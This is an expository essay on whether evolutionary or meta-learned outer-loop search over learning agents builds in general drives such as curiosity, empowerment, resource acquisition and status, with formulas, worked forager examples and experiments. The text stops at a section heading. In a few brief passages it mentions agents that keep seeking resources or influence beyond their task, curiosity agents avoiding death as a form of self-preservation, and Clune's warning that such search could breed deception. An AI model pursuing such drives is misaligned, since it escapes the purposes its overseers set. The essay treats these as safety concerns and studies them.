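# Whether evolutionary search over learning agents selects general drives such as curiosity and empowerment

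## Two loops of search, and what counts as a drive

Evolutionary search over learning agents is a way of building artificial intelligence in which one search runs inside another. A slow outer search produces learners, lets each one learn for a whole lifetime, and keeps the kinds that did best. The fast inner search is the trial and error through which a single learner adapts to its environment. Natural selection and animal learning are related in roughly this way. Humans eat and mate, but they also explore unfamiliar things, practise skills with no immediate use, accumulate possessions and care about their status. This suggests that an artificial outer search might build in similarly broad motives, though it might instead produce learners whose rewards stay close to the task. The difference matters for safety, because an agent that finds resources or influence rewarding in themselves would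 keep seeking them after its task no longer required them.

Suppose that a hundred simulated foragers each live in a maze for 10,000 steps. Each forager starts with no knowledge and has a fixed rule that turns what happens to it into a numerical reward, which it learns to increase. The rule has two settings, one for how much reward the forager gets for eating and one for how much it gets for entering a cell it has seldom visited. The food is in different places in each lifetime. At the end, the experimenter counts the food each forager ate and takes the settings of the ten that ate most. These settings are copied, with small random changes, into a hundred new foragers, which inherit nothing that the earlier ones learned. If the novelty setting is reliably above zero after many generations, the outer loop has built in a reward for novelty, even though the experimenter counted only food.

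Learning from a numerical reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of one branch of the field, describes the general form of the nested version, in which the outer loop learns the learning algorithm, or parts of it, and the inner loop uses that algorithm to learn how to behave.

Nothing here requires evolution. The outer loop can also follow a gradient, that is, calculate which small change to the dials would have improved the result. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the recipe compactly. Write θ for what the learner has learned so far and α for a dial. The learner takes one step of ordinary learning with α held fixed:

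θ′ = θ − η ∇L_inner(θ; α)

Here η is the size of the step and L_inner is the error that the learner is reducing. A separate outer error, L_outer, then scores the updated learner, and the chain rule gives the effect of the dial on that score:

dL_outer/dα = (∂θ′/∂α)ᵀ ∇L_outer(θ′)

The outer loop moves α in the direction that lowers L_outer, and repeats. Evolution needs only one number per lifetime, whereas this method often has to trace the effect of α through the entire learning process. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, notes that limits on computing power and memory therefore restrict how long the training tasks can last. This could matter a good deal for curiosity, because the benefits of exploring tend to arrive late, and an outer loop that scores only a short stretch of learning may never measure them.

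In the maze, fitness is the count of food at the end, which the forager never sees. The reward function is the rule with the two dials. Learned value is the forager's estimate of the reward it can expect from where it stands, so a corridor that has often led to food acquires a high value even though the corridor itself gives no reward. Behaviour is the path the forager walks. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, match the reward function to what psychologists call primary reward, which evolution has wired in, and learned value to secondary reward, which a thing acquires by repeatedly coming before a primary reward. Their optimal reward function is the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness. From here on, "drive" refers to a primary reward, which is present from the start of a lifetime.

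Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, sees the same pattern in learning and evolution. A backgammon program learns to value an early move because such moves have tended to precede a win, and evolution made play rewarding because play tended to precede reproductive success.

### Exploring for its own sake, and exploring because it pays

Two foragers from different runs may both walk into unfamiliar rooms for different reasons. One gets a little reward for every unfamiliar cell. The other gets reward only from food, but it has learned that food patches run out and that fresh ones are usually in rooms it has not yet seen. An observer might not be able to tell them apart, but only the first has a drive for novelty. The second explores as a means to food, which makes its exploration instrumental behaviour.

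People differ in the same way. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) borrows the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and one for the grade. It adds a child who does homework because they believe it will help them get a job. The child's motive is internal, since nobody is making them do the work, but it is still instrumental.

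The two foragers behave differently when conditions change. If new rooms stop containing food, the instrumental explorer should eventually stop exploring them, while the forager with a fixed reward for novelty continues. Near the end of its life, an ideal instrumental explorer stops exploring because it has no time left to use what it might find, whereas the fixed reward for novelty is the same on the last day as on any other. Behavior in the first hours of life also helps tell them apart, because a forager that has learned nothing cannot yet have learned that exploring leads to food.

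The outer loop can also leave the reward function alone and shape the learner's starting network so that it explores by something like habit. Clune describes recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries a memory from step to step. The outer loop sets the connection strengths, and all learning within a lifetime happens in that activity. On simple tasks, such networks learned when to explore and when to exploit. This exploration comes from the outer loop but doesn't require a built-in reward for novelty, so by the definition above it is not a drive. Evidence that an outer loop produces agents that explore is therefore not enough to show that it produces curious ones.

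In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) similarly call the category of curious agents "computational, not behavioral". They count an agent as curious if it picks its actions according to how much it expects to learn from them, not merely if it tries many different things.

### Why psychologists settled on a built-in motive

Psychologists faced this problem in animals long before it arose in software. Clark Hull, whose theory was the leading one in the 1940s, held that all behaviour stems from bodily needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and avoiding pain, either directly or through learned association. On this view, animals explore only because exploring has led them to something they need, such as food.

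In 1950 Harry Harlow and two co-workers reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at a mechanical puzzle, and learn to unlatch it without error, with no food or water as a reward. They proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain this behavior. Barto lists similar findings. Hungry rats sometimes explored a new space instead of eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

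None of this refutes Hull outright, since his defenders could posit an earlier pairing with food. Two other observations are stronger evidence against him. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to anything. And a secondary reward loses its effect unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without further pairing. Daniel Berlyne, who did much of the work on what makes a stimulus interesting, concluded that exploration was unlikely to be "a derivative of hunger, thirst, sexual appetite, pain" and the like. Singh and colleagues stress that nobody doubted that exploring helps animals survive. The dispute was over whether each animal learns the value of exploring or inherits the motive to explore, and they judge that most of the evidence favours inheritance.

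Researchers agreed less about what animals inherit. Berlyne pointed to novelty, surprise and complexity. In 1959, Robert White argued instead for a general urge towards competence, meaning dealing effectively with one's surroundings. Barto broadly sides with White because he thinks control mattered more than prediction in the evolution of cognition. He concedes that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who pioneered artificial curiosity, would say prediction mattered more. The formulas that follow divide along much the same line.

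### Rewards for novelty and for surprise

The simplest candidate is a novelty bonus, which pays the agent for reaching states that it has rarely visited:

r(s) = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and β sets the weight of the bonus. If β is 1 and the count includes the current visit, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) traces the formula to Strehl and Littman in 2008 and gives a variant in which the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards. Literal counting doesn't work when an agent sees through a camera and no two images are identical. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore replaces the count with a "pseudo-count" derived from a model of how probable each image is given the earlier ones.

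A second candidate pays for surprise. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the model's error. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested at scale:

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a the action, x′ the next observation and φ(x′) a compressed description of it. The reward is larger when the model assigned the outcome a lower probability. One version of the agent, trained on this signal alone with no game score, outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games tested.

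The agents also learned to avoid dying. Nothing rewarded survival itself, but death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. A single drive therefore produced a sort of self-preservation as instrumental behaviour, so the same agent can have both. Burda and colleagues urge caution about the scores because game designers lay out their worlds so that new sights and progress go together. In a few games they did not, and the curious agent did worse than random play.

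Rewarding surprise has a well-known weakness, the noisy-television problem. Suppose the maze contains a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps receiving reward. Burda and colleagues note that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the outcome, its irreducible unpredictability. A fair coin would therefore give one bit of reward per toss forever. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes an everyday version, leaves moving in a breeze.

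Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze with a single reward, at the far end from the start. Agents with no curiosity never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and an action for changing the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

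*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists several reasons a prediction can fail. The agent may have seen too few examples, the world may be random, the model may lack some information or be too simple, or training may have gone badly. Only a shortage of examples gives the agent a reason to explore.

The television also helps to distinguish a drive from a calculation. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) measures the value of exploration by how much the information gained improves later decisions, so watching random pictures is worth nothing. An agent that explores because it calculates this value should stop watching once it understands that the pictures are random, while an agent with a drive, such as a built-in reward for prediction error, would still be rewarded for watching.

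### Rewards for learning

The obvious fix is to reward improvement in prediction, which researchers usually call learning progress, instead of prediction error. Random pictures never become more predictable, so they stop producing reward. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber had encountered the problem and proposed this kind of fix by 1991.

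Information gain is the more exact relative. The agent holds a range of hypotheses θ about how its world works, with a probability for each, and the reward is the expected distance between its beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before:

IG(a) = E[ D_KL( p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ) ]

In this formula, h is the history so far, a is the action, and s′ is the state that follows. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and E averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever opens a door and that it does nothing. The first pull shows the agent which is true and yields one bit. A second pull yields zero, as does tossing a coin the agent already knows to be fair, because no toss can change its beliefs about how the coin works.

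*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds this quantity to the ordinary task reward with a weight η (a different η from the step size above), which the paper describes as controlling "the urge to explore". An outer loop could tune a weight like this.

In theory, this solves the noisy television problem. But the exact calculation is infeasible for large models, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it, which can introduce errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still lists reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests its own reward for improvement on a 30 by 30 grid, where half the cells show learnable, fixed patterns and half show fresh noise. The agent starts on the border between the halves and is scored only on how well it learns the fixed patterns.

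### Rewards for control

Empowerment is about influence, where the rewards above are about knowledge. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the term engineers use for the most information that a communication line can reliably carry. Here the line runs from the agent's actions through the world to its own sensors:

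E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits the observation reveals about which sequence the agent carried out. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not what it does. If every action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

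An agent on a 5 by 5 grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and it doesn't move if it walks into a wall. From the centre, one action can put it in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only 3 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An agent with a drive for empowerment would therefore leave the corner. How strongly it would prefer the centre depends on how many actions ahead empowerment is calculated.

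| Actions ahead | From the centre | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

With a horizon of eight actions, every cell can be reached from every other, so the preference disappears. An outer loop that built in empowerment would also have to set the horizon.

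Unlike surprise, the mutual information between an agent's actions and the next state does not increase with noise. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the variety of possible next states minus the variety that remains once the action is known. A screen showing pictures unrelated to the agent's actions adds equally to both terms, so its contribution cancels out.

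Empowerment is also distinct from curiosity. Salge and colleagues say they did not design it for exploration, since an agent with many options where it is has no reason to move, even if it knows little about its surroundings. Their motivating example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They argue that money in a bank account, rank among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium all fit the same formula, and they conjecture that organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment.

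Resource acquisition and status-seeking have no formula as settled as these. A drive for resources is broader than hunger. It rewards the agent when its stock of something widely useful (energy, money, computing time) grows, whether or not the agent has a use for more now. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, observes that motives aimed at material resources fade when the agent has enough and return when it runs short, while motives aimed at knowledge fade for good once the agent has learned what it set out to learn. A drive to accumulate without limit would not fade at all. A drive for status rewards the agent for its rank among others or for their deference. Because rank is relative, one agent's gain is usually another's loss.

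It is especially hard to tell whether an agent has a drive for money or deference or seeks them as a means to something else. More of either helps with almost any goal, so watching an agent collect them gives little evidence about its reward function.

### How it became a question about AI

Clune's 2019 paper gave this work, much of it from animal psychology and robotics, a more direct bearing on AI. Researchers were designing the parts of intelligent systems by hand, piece by piece. Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would instead learn the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, and the training environments. In support, Clune pointed out that learned systems had already displaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and that Darwinian evolution was the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Clune objected to calling the approach evolutionary, because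 the outer loop could use gradients equally well.

Clune's table of parts that such an algorithm might discover includes intelligent exploration, with intrinsic motivation as the example. In his approach, the outer loop determines whether an agent gets a curiosity reward, which an engineer decides in the manual approach.

Part of the programme now works on standard benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) cites DiscoRL, a learning rule that an outer loop discovered and Oh and colleagues published in 2025. It matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games. The outer loop found a way of learning from reward rather than a new thing to be rewarded for, so the result leaves the question of drives open.

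Clune also warned that an outer loop modelled on nature's competition might produce agents with "violence, hatred, jealousy, deception, cunning, or worse", because those traits helped their ancestors win. The researcher who set up the competition might not realise that it favoured those traits.

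## Theory: when selection rewards something other than fitness

An outer loop can have reason to build in curiosity even when the experimenter scores a forager only on the food it eats. The forager has to learn from its rewards, and a reward that matches the score exactly can be very hard to learn from. A forager rewarded only for eating has no way to tell whether it is searching well or badly until it finds its first meal.

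### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues turned this into a formula in 2010. Their optimal reward function is

r* = argmax over r in R of E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

In the formula, A is the agent without its reward function: the learning algorithm, the memory and all the settings. A(r) is that agent with reward function r. M is one environment, such as a maze with its own layout of food, drawn from a distribution P. A lifetime of A(r) in M produces a history h, the record of everything the agent observed and did, and F converts h into a number, the agent's fitness. The two E's average fitness over chance events within a lifetime and over environments. Argmax selects the reward function with the highest average fitness from R, the set available to the outer loop. Fitness depends on r only through what the agent does, so a forager could collect a lot of reward and still have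 zero fitness.

One candidate in R is the fitness-based reward, r_F, whose total over a lifetime equals the agent's fitness. If fitness is the number of children, r_F pays 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Write J(r) for the average fitness that the agent reaches with reward function r. Then

J(r*) = max over r in R of J(r) ≥ J(r_F)

because the highest value in a set cannot be lower than the value of one of its members. That is the whole proof, and it is correspondingly weak. It leaves open whether the optimal reward ever does strictly better, and what it looks like if so. It also concerns an average over P, so r* may do worse than r_F in a particular maze, or in a new set of mazes. And a real outer loop tries only some of the candidates, on a limited number of lifetimes, so it could settle on something worse than r_F. Singh and colleagues accept this. Their argument needs only that some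 reward functions give an advantage over others, which depends on the learner.

### An example with one untried option

Suppose a forager lives for T turns and visits one of two food patches each turn. The familiar patch yields 0.5 units of food per turn. The other patch's yield is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 at the start of each lifetime and then stays fixed, so a single visit reveals it.

A forager that never tries the new patch collects 0.5T. One that tries it expects 0.5 on the first turn, the average of the range, and afterwards keeps to the better patch. Half the time the new patch is worse and the forager goes back to 0.5. The other half of the time the new patch is better, and then it pays 0.75 on average. Each later turn is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and the comparison is

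0.5 + 0.625(T − 1) against 0.5T

Trying gains 0.125 for every turn after the first. Now suppose that the first try kills the forager with probability q, in which case it collects nothing at all. Trying then pays only if

(1 − q) × [0.5 + 0.625(T − 1)] > 0.5T

| Turns in a lifetime | Food without trying | Food with one safe try | Trying pays if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
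| 2 | 1.0 | 1.125 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.125 | 18.4% |
| 100 | 50.0 | 62.375 | 19.8% |

The limit approaches 20% for very long lives but never exceeds it, because a longer life increases both the forager's potential losses and its potential gains.

A planner that can do this sum needs no reward except food. A novelty bonus could only harm it, for instance by making it try a new patch when the risk of death is 25%. A short-sighted learner compares only the food it expects on the next turn. Without any risk, it expects 0.5 from either patch and has no reason to try the new one. With a 10% risk of death, it expects 0.45 from the new patch and 0.5 from the known one, so it stays where it is, although trying the new patch would yield 5.51 over ten turns, compared with 5 for staying. A bonus of slightly more than 0.05 for an untried patch corrects this mistake. The bonus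 has to stop after the first visit, because a permanent bonus of 0.1 would keep the forager at a patch that turned out to yield only 0.45.

So the best reward function differs between two learners with the same fitness function and environments. *BAMDP Shaping* gives a general account of the difference. It splits the value of an agent's situation into the value of opportunity, which is what its current position would be worth if it had learned nothing, and the value of information, which is what its experience so far adds. An ideal planner counts both, but commonly used learning algorithms leave out the value of information, which is why designers so often add novelty bonuses to them. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, and there is a one in ten chance that a nearby bush is better. Even a caterpillar that plans ideally never checks the bush if it gives later rewards too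 little weight.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Designers usually give an agent their own goal as its reward, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a different reward is often better because it can compensate for the limits of real agents.

Sorg and colleagues varied one such limit, the number of moves ahead that an agent can plan. A simulated bird moved about a grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its end. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm, but from the worst position it needed to look eight moves ahead. For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same situation.

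At depth zero the bird moved at random, so no reward could help it. At depth eight or more, the reward for eating was already optimal by itself. At depths in between, the mixture helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two moves further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern holds elsewhere, with learners of moderate ability benefiting most and an agent without limits not benefiting at all. The patch example gives a reason to believe this.

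A second limit produced a less familiar drive, to avoid places where predictions keep failing. Part of the bird's world was now a dark room covering two squares that it could not tell apart, so its model of its own movements failed there. When rewarded only for eating worms, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other side sometimes, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward function found raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of an agent that always took the long way round. It rewarded eating, gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions, and imposed a large penalty wherever the bird's predictions kept failing.

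The penalty is a general drive because it doesn't refer to any particular object or place. It also worked in another world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. With the same rounded weights, the bird came close to the best known performance in both worlds. But the penalty drove the bird away from what it could not predict, which is the reverse of what a reward for surprise would do. An outer loop may therefore find a general drive that is nearly the opposite of curiosity. Sorg and colleagues also chose the ingredients by hand, as likely remedies for the limits they had imposed, so their results show that such rewards help, but not whether a freer search would find them.

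### Why people care about more than descendants

Economists found a similar problem when studying human preferences. Evolution selects for leaving more descendants, yet people want food, sex and a pleasant view, and will have fewer children to get more of other things.

Selection can favor an inborn preference over learning from offspring counts, partly because an individual has too few descendants to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine two ways of living. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual that sees one trial of each and then commits to the option with the better result, flipping a coin if they tie, picks B a third of the time. It averages 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for an individual born with a liking for A. If both types start in equal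 numbers, those born with the liking outnumber the learners by about four to one after 20 generations.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out how strong such a liking should be. Their agent makes a single decision, to accept an option such as a meal or to reject it. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival and reproduction, with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The agent gets a noisy signal about each probability and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success gives it a utility of 1, and the act of accepting gives it a utility of y whatever happens next. Let Δ be the true difference p − q and δ the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent accepts when y + δ is above zero, and its chance of success is highest when

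E[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when the two choices are equally good on average. If it reads its signals correctly, this happens when its estimate of the difference is zero, so the best y is zero and the agent should value only descendants. If it misjudges choices that are nearly equal, it does better with a built-in liking or dislike for the act itself.

In one example, the agent chooses between an option that succeeds with probability p and another that succeeds with probability q. The value of p is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent sees only a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, which it treats as q. With no liking for the first option, the agent succeeds half the time. The best liking, y = 1/3, raises its success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time,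 so the liking closes a little under half of the gap.

How much an agent should be built to like an act depends on its error in judging the act's value, so even a very valuable act may need no built-in liking. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need no built-in taste for courtship if they like sex and know what leads to it. By the same reasoning, an agent that understands what money can buy needs no drive for money.

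The result depends on the agent having to use one rule for every kind of signal. If evolution could supply the right rule for each situation, it would only need to make success rewarding. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction by arguing that a mutation can easily make carrots taste slightly better, whereas an inherited understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would need a vast number of coordinated changes.

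In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) instead divide the relevant knowledge between the individual and "nature", their shorthand for selection over many generations. Nature has information s about lasting facts, such as the value of fatty food. The individual has information t about present circumstances, such as where the prey is. An individual born knowing s could simply maximise its offspring. If nature could instead specify the right reward for every possible t, the individual would be an automaton. They consider both cases unrealistic for humans and study the one in which s shapes the utility function and the individual then does the best it can with t. They prove that if utility is offspring plus one extra term, which depends only on the action and on s, the individual makes the best choice given both s and t.

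In their simplest example, the ideal action equals an unknown number σ, and s and t are independent noisy readings of it. If x is the action chosen, an optimal utility function is

U = −(x − σ)² − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

The first term is fitness, which falls as the action moves away from the ideal. The second rewards the individual for staying close to what worked for its ancestors. Its weight depends on λ, nature's share of the total precision. If nature's reading is three times as precise as the individual's, λ is 0.75, the weight is 3, and the individual chooses 0.75s + 0.25t. Rayo and Robson use this to explain why a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Approaching a bear is seldom a good idea, whereas whether to cross a river depends on conditions that only the hiker can see.

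This theorem also needs strong assumptions. Higher readings must indicate higher values of the unknown state, a higher state must make more of each action worthwhile, and doing more of one action must never reduce the benefit of another. The individual must also maximise expected utility without error. More importantly for curiosity, both models involve a single decision, so they explain a taste for sugar better than an urge to explore, because the agent has no later turn on which to use what it learned.

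Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility fills gaps in an agent's predictions. They object to a claim they find in both models, that how much an agent likes an act is unrelated to how much the act helps it reproduce. If agents tend to underestimate the benefits of helpful acts, the two will be correlated. This is a good point about the general theory but somewhat unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who themselves say that options of high expected value will tend to have high utility. Korb and Brumley make a stronger argument when they call it absurd to suppose that evolution would make no use of memory, since an agent that remembers how earlier choices turned out can fill some of the gaps by learning.

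Their simulations also vary the order in which abilities evolve, which the equations leave out. Simulated agents on a grid initially underestimated the benefit of an act. Their average liking for the act ended at 0.84 when liking could evolve from the start and prediction only from step 150, at 0.63 when both could evolve from the start, and at 0.40 when prediction had the head start. A drive may thus persist after some of the need for it has gone, but these runs stopped after 501 steps, and the excess might have disappeared later.

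A broader objection is that evolution does not maximise anything. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that organisms only have to be good enough to persist, and that no common scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. This matters less for an artificial outer loop, which usually has a score. They also argue that drives such as hunger, heat and thirst act more like constraints than like quantities to increase, because they have lethal limits. This second argument applies to artificial evolution as well as natural evolution. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk below a limit may do best to forage only half the time, at random, and maximising a single numerical reward cannot capture that goal. Even the best reward function in R may therefore achieve less than separate drives with separate limits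 could.

### Bonuses that fade and drives that last

A designer who adds a bonus usually wants the learner to reach the same final behaviour sooner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses guarantee this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to food. For each step from s to s′, add the bonus

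F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the learner shrinks a reward for each turn it has to wait. Over a long life with bounded potentials, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting state's potential remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so every way of behaving gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. For example, if a room has potential 3 and the corridor next to it has potential 0, then without discounting the agent gains 3 when it enters the room and loses 3 when it leaves. A plain bonus of 3 for entering could instead keep a forager walking in and out for the rest of its life. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment,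 no other form of added reward guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that lacks them but has its initial value estimates set from the potentials. Such shaping gives the learner a head start, which experience gradually overwrites.

A drive is supposed to last, and Singh and colleagues note that the rewards psychologists call intrinsic last as long as the reward for food. They give two reasons why an outer loop might need a lasting reward. First, the benefit may come so late that a temporary bonus would have worn off by then, as in their experiment with boxes that hold no food for the first half of life. Second, the learner may be unable to reach the best behaviour however long it lives. The bird in the dark room, for example, never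 acquires a correct model of the room, so it needs a reward that permanently changes what it aims for.

Some curiosity rewards lie between a head start and a permanent drive. *BAMDP Shaping* extends potentials from the agent's position to everything it has experienced. If such a potential can only rise and has a ceiling, the bonus eventually runs out, and the best behaviour under the combined reward ends up close to the best behaviour for the task. One such potential is the number of different levers an agent has tried. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, a bonus based on that number made the agent try more levers and still let it settle on the right one. A bonus for variety in its last ten pulls kept drawing it away from the right lever.

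A reward for information gain can run out, like the count of levers, but a reward paid every turn for holding resources or outranking others does not. If an outer loop builds in both kinds of reward, the one for information gain should distort the agent's mature behaviour less.

### When selection would favour a general drive

The patch example shows that an outer loop will build in a drive to explore only if environments differ between lifetimes but stay fairly stable within each one. If the new patch yielded 0.8 in every lifetime, the outer loop could reward going there, and the forager would collect 0.8 a turn without exploring. If the yield changed at random every turn, the forager would learn nothing useful from trying the patch once.

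For selection to favour a reward other than fitness, the learner has to be limited but still able to use what it finds. Singh and colleagues say that a reward for fitness alone would eventually be enough for an agent with unlimited time, a stable world and a learning method certain to reach the best behaviour. Agents that explore by planning, or through memory in a recurrent network, may also gain little from an exploration bonus.

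The better the familiar patch, the longer the forager must live to benefit from trying an unfamiliar one. When the familiar patch yields 0.5, two turns are enough. When it yields 0.6, the first try loses 0.1 on average and each later turn gains 0.08 on average, so trying is worthwhile in lives of three turns or more. When it yields 0.9, the forager needs more than 81 turns. The outer loop must also score the whole life.

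The risk also has to be tolerable, and the kind of danger matters as much as its size. Samuelson and Swinkels compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose a swamp with poisonous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the others no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes all the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier per encounter, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying there without any warning. Selection should therefore favor an innate fear of dangers that kill without warning. Where most unfamiliar things are like the swamp, the argument for a novelty bonus becomes an argument for a fear of novelty.

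These conditions alone do not favour general drives over specific ones, because a taste for food also helps a limited learner in a varied world. Singh and colleagues expect the reward function to capture whatever stays the same across environments and leave the rest to learning, but what stays the same may be concrete.

Suppose that in half of all lifetimes the untried patch is red and always fatal, and in the other half it is blue and safe. Over ten turns, a forager with a taste for blue collects 5.6 on average, because it tries the blue patches and avoids the red ones. A forager with a novelty bonus that sends it to any untried patch collects 3.1, which is less than the 5 it would get by staying put. The specific reward does better here because colour reliably predicts safety. Now suppose that the colours mean something different in every lifetime and that only one patch in ten is fatal.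 A taste for blue now yields 5.3, because the forager passes up half of the patches even though colour no longer predicts safety, while a novelty bonus yields 5.5. An outer loop should favour the general drive when the particulars change between lifetimes but untried things are still often worth trying. It can select that drive only if R, the set of candidate reward functions, includes it.

Rayo and Robson's model supports the same conclusion, because the built-in term has the most weight where ancestral experience is most precise. That experience is precise about specific things such as sugar or large predators, but across many unrelated tasks it might be precise only about abstractions such as novelty or control. Selection would therefore probably produce a mixture, with specific rewards where the world is constant enough and general ones elsewhere.

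The theory supports drives for novelty and information gain better than drives for resources or empowerment. It identifies a clear gap between the value of exploring and the part of that value a short-sighted learner can see. A drive for resources or empowerment could fill a similar gap, since reserves and open options tend to bring benefits late and in many different ways. However, none of these models derives such a drive, and Rayo and Robson treat money as a means that people learn to value rather than something they want from birth.

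The support for a status drive is even weaker. Rayo and Robson sketch a case in which an individual benefits from choosing something similar to what another has chosen, because the choice reveals what the other knew. They call this keeping up with the Joneses, but it rewards imitation and gives no reason to want to be ahead. Selection would favor a drive to outrank others only if fitness itself depended on rank. The optimal reward formula uses a fixed distribution of environments, and Samuelson and Swinkels assume that an agent's success does not depend on the rest of the population. Competition violates these assumptions, because each agent's environment then includes the other agents, whose drives the outer loop is changing at the same time.

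## Experiments that search over reward functions

The most direct way to look for an optimal reward function is to try thousands of candidates and see which scores best.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) first simulated an animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. The animal's fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

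The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best food-only reward also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because an animal that disliked thirst too strongly avoided it far more often but had low fitness. So selecting only for food in the outer loop produced a reward for water, as the theory predicts. But thirst is a specific drive, and most people would have guessed this one in advance.

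### Boxes and worms

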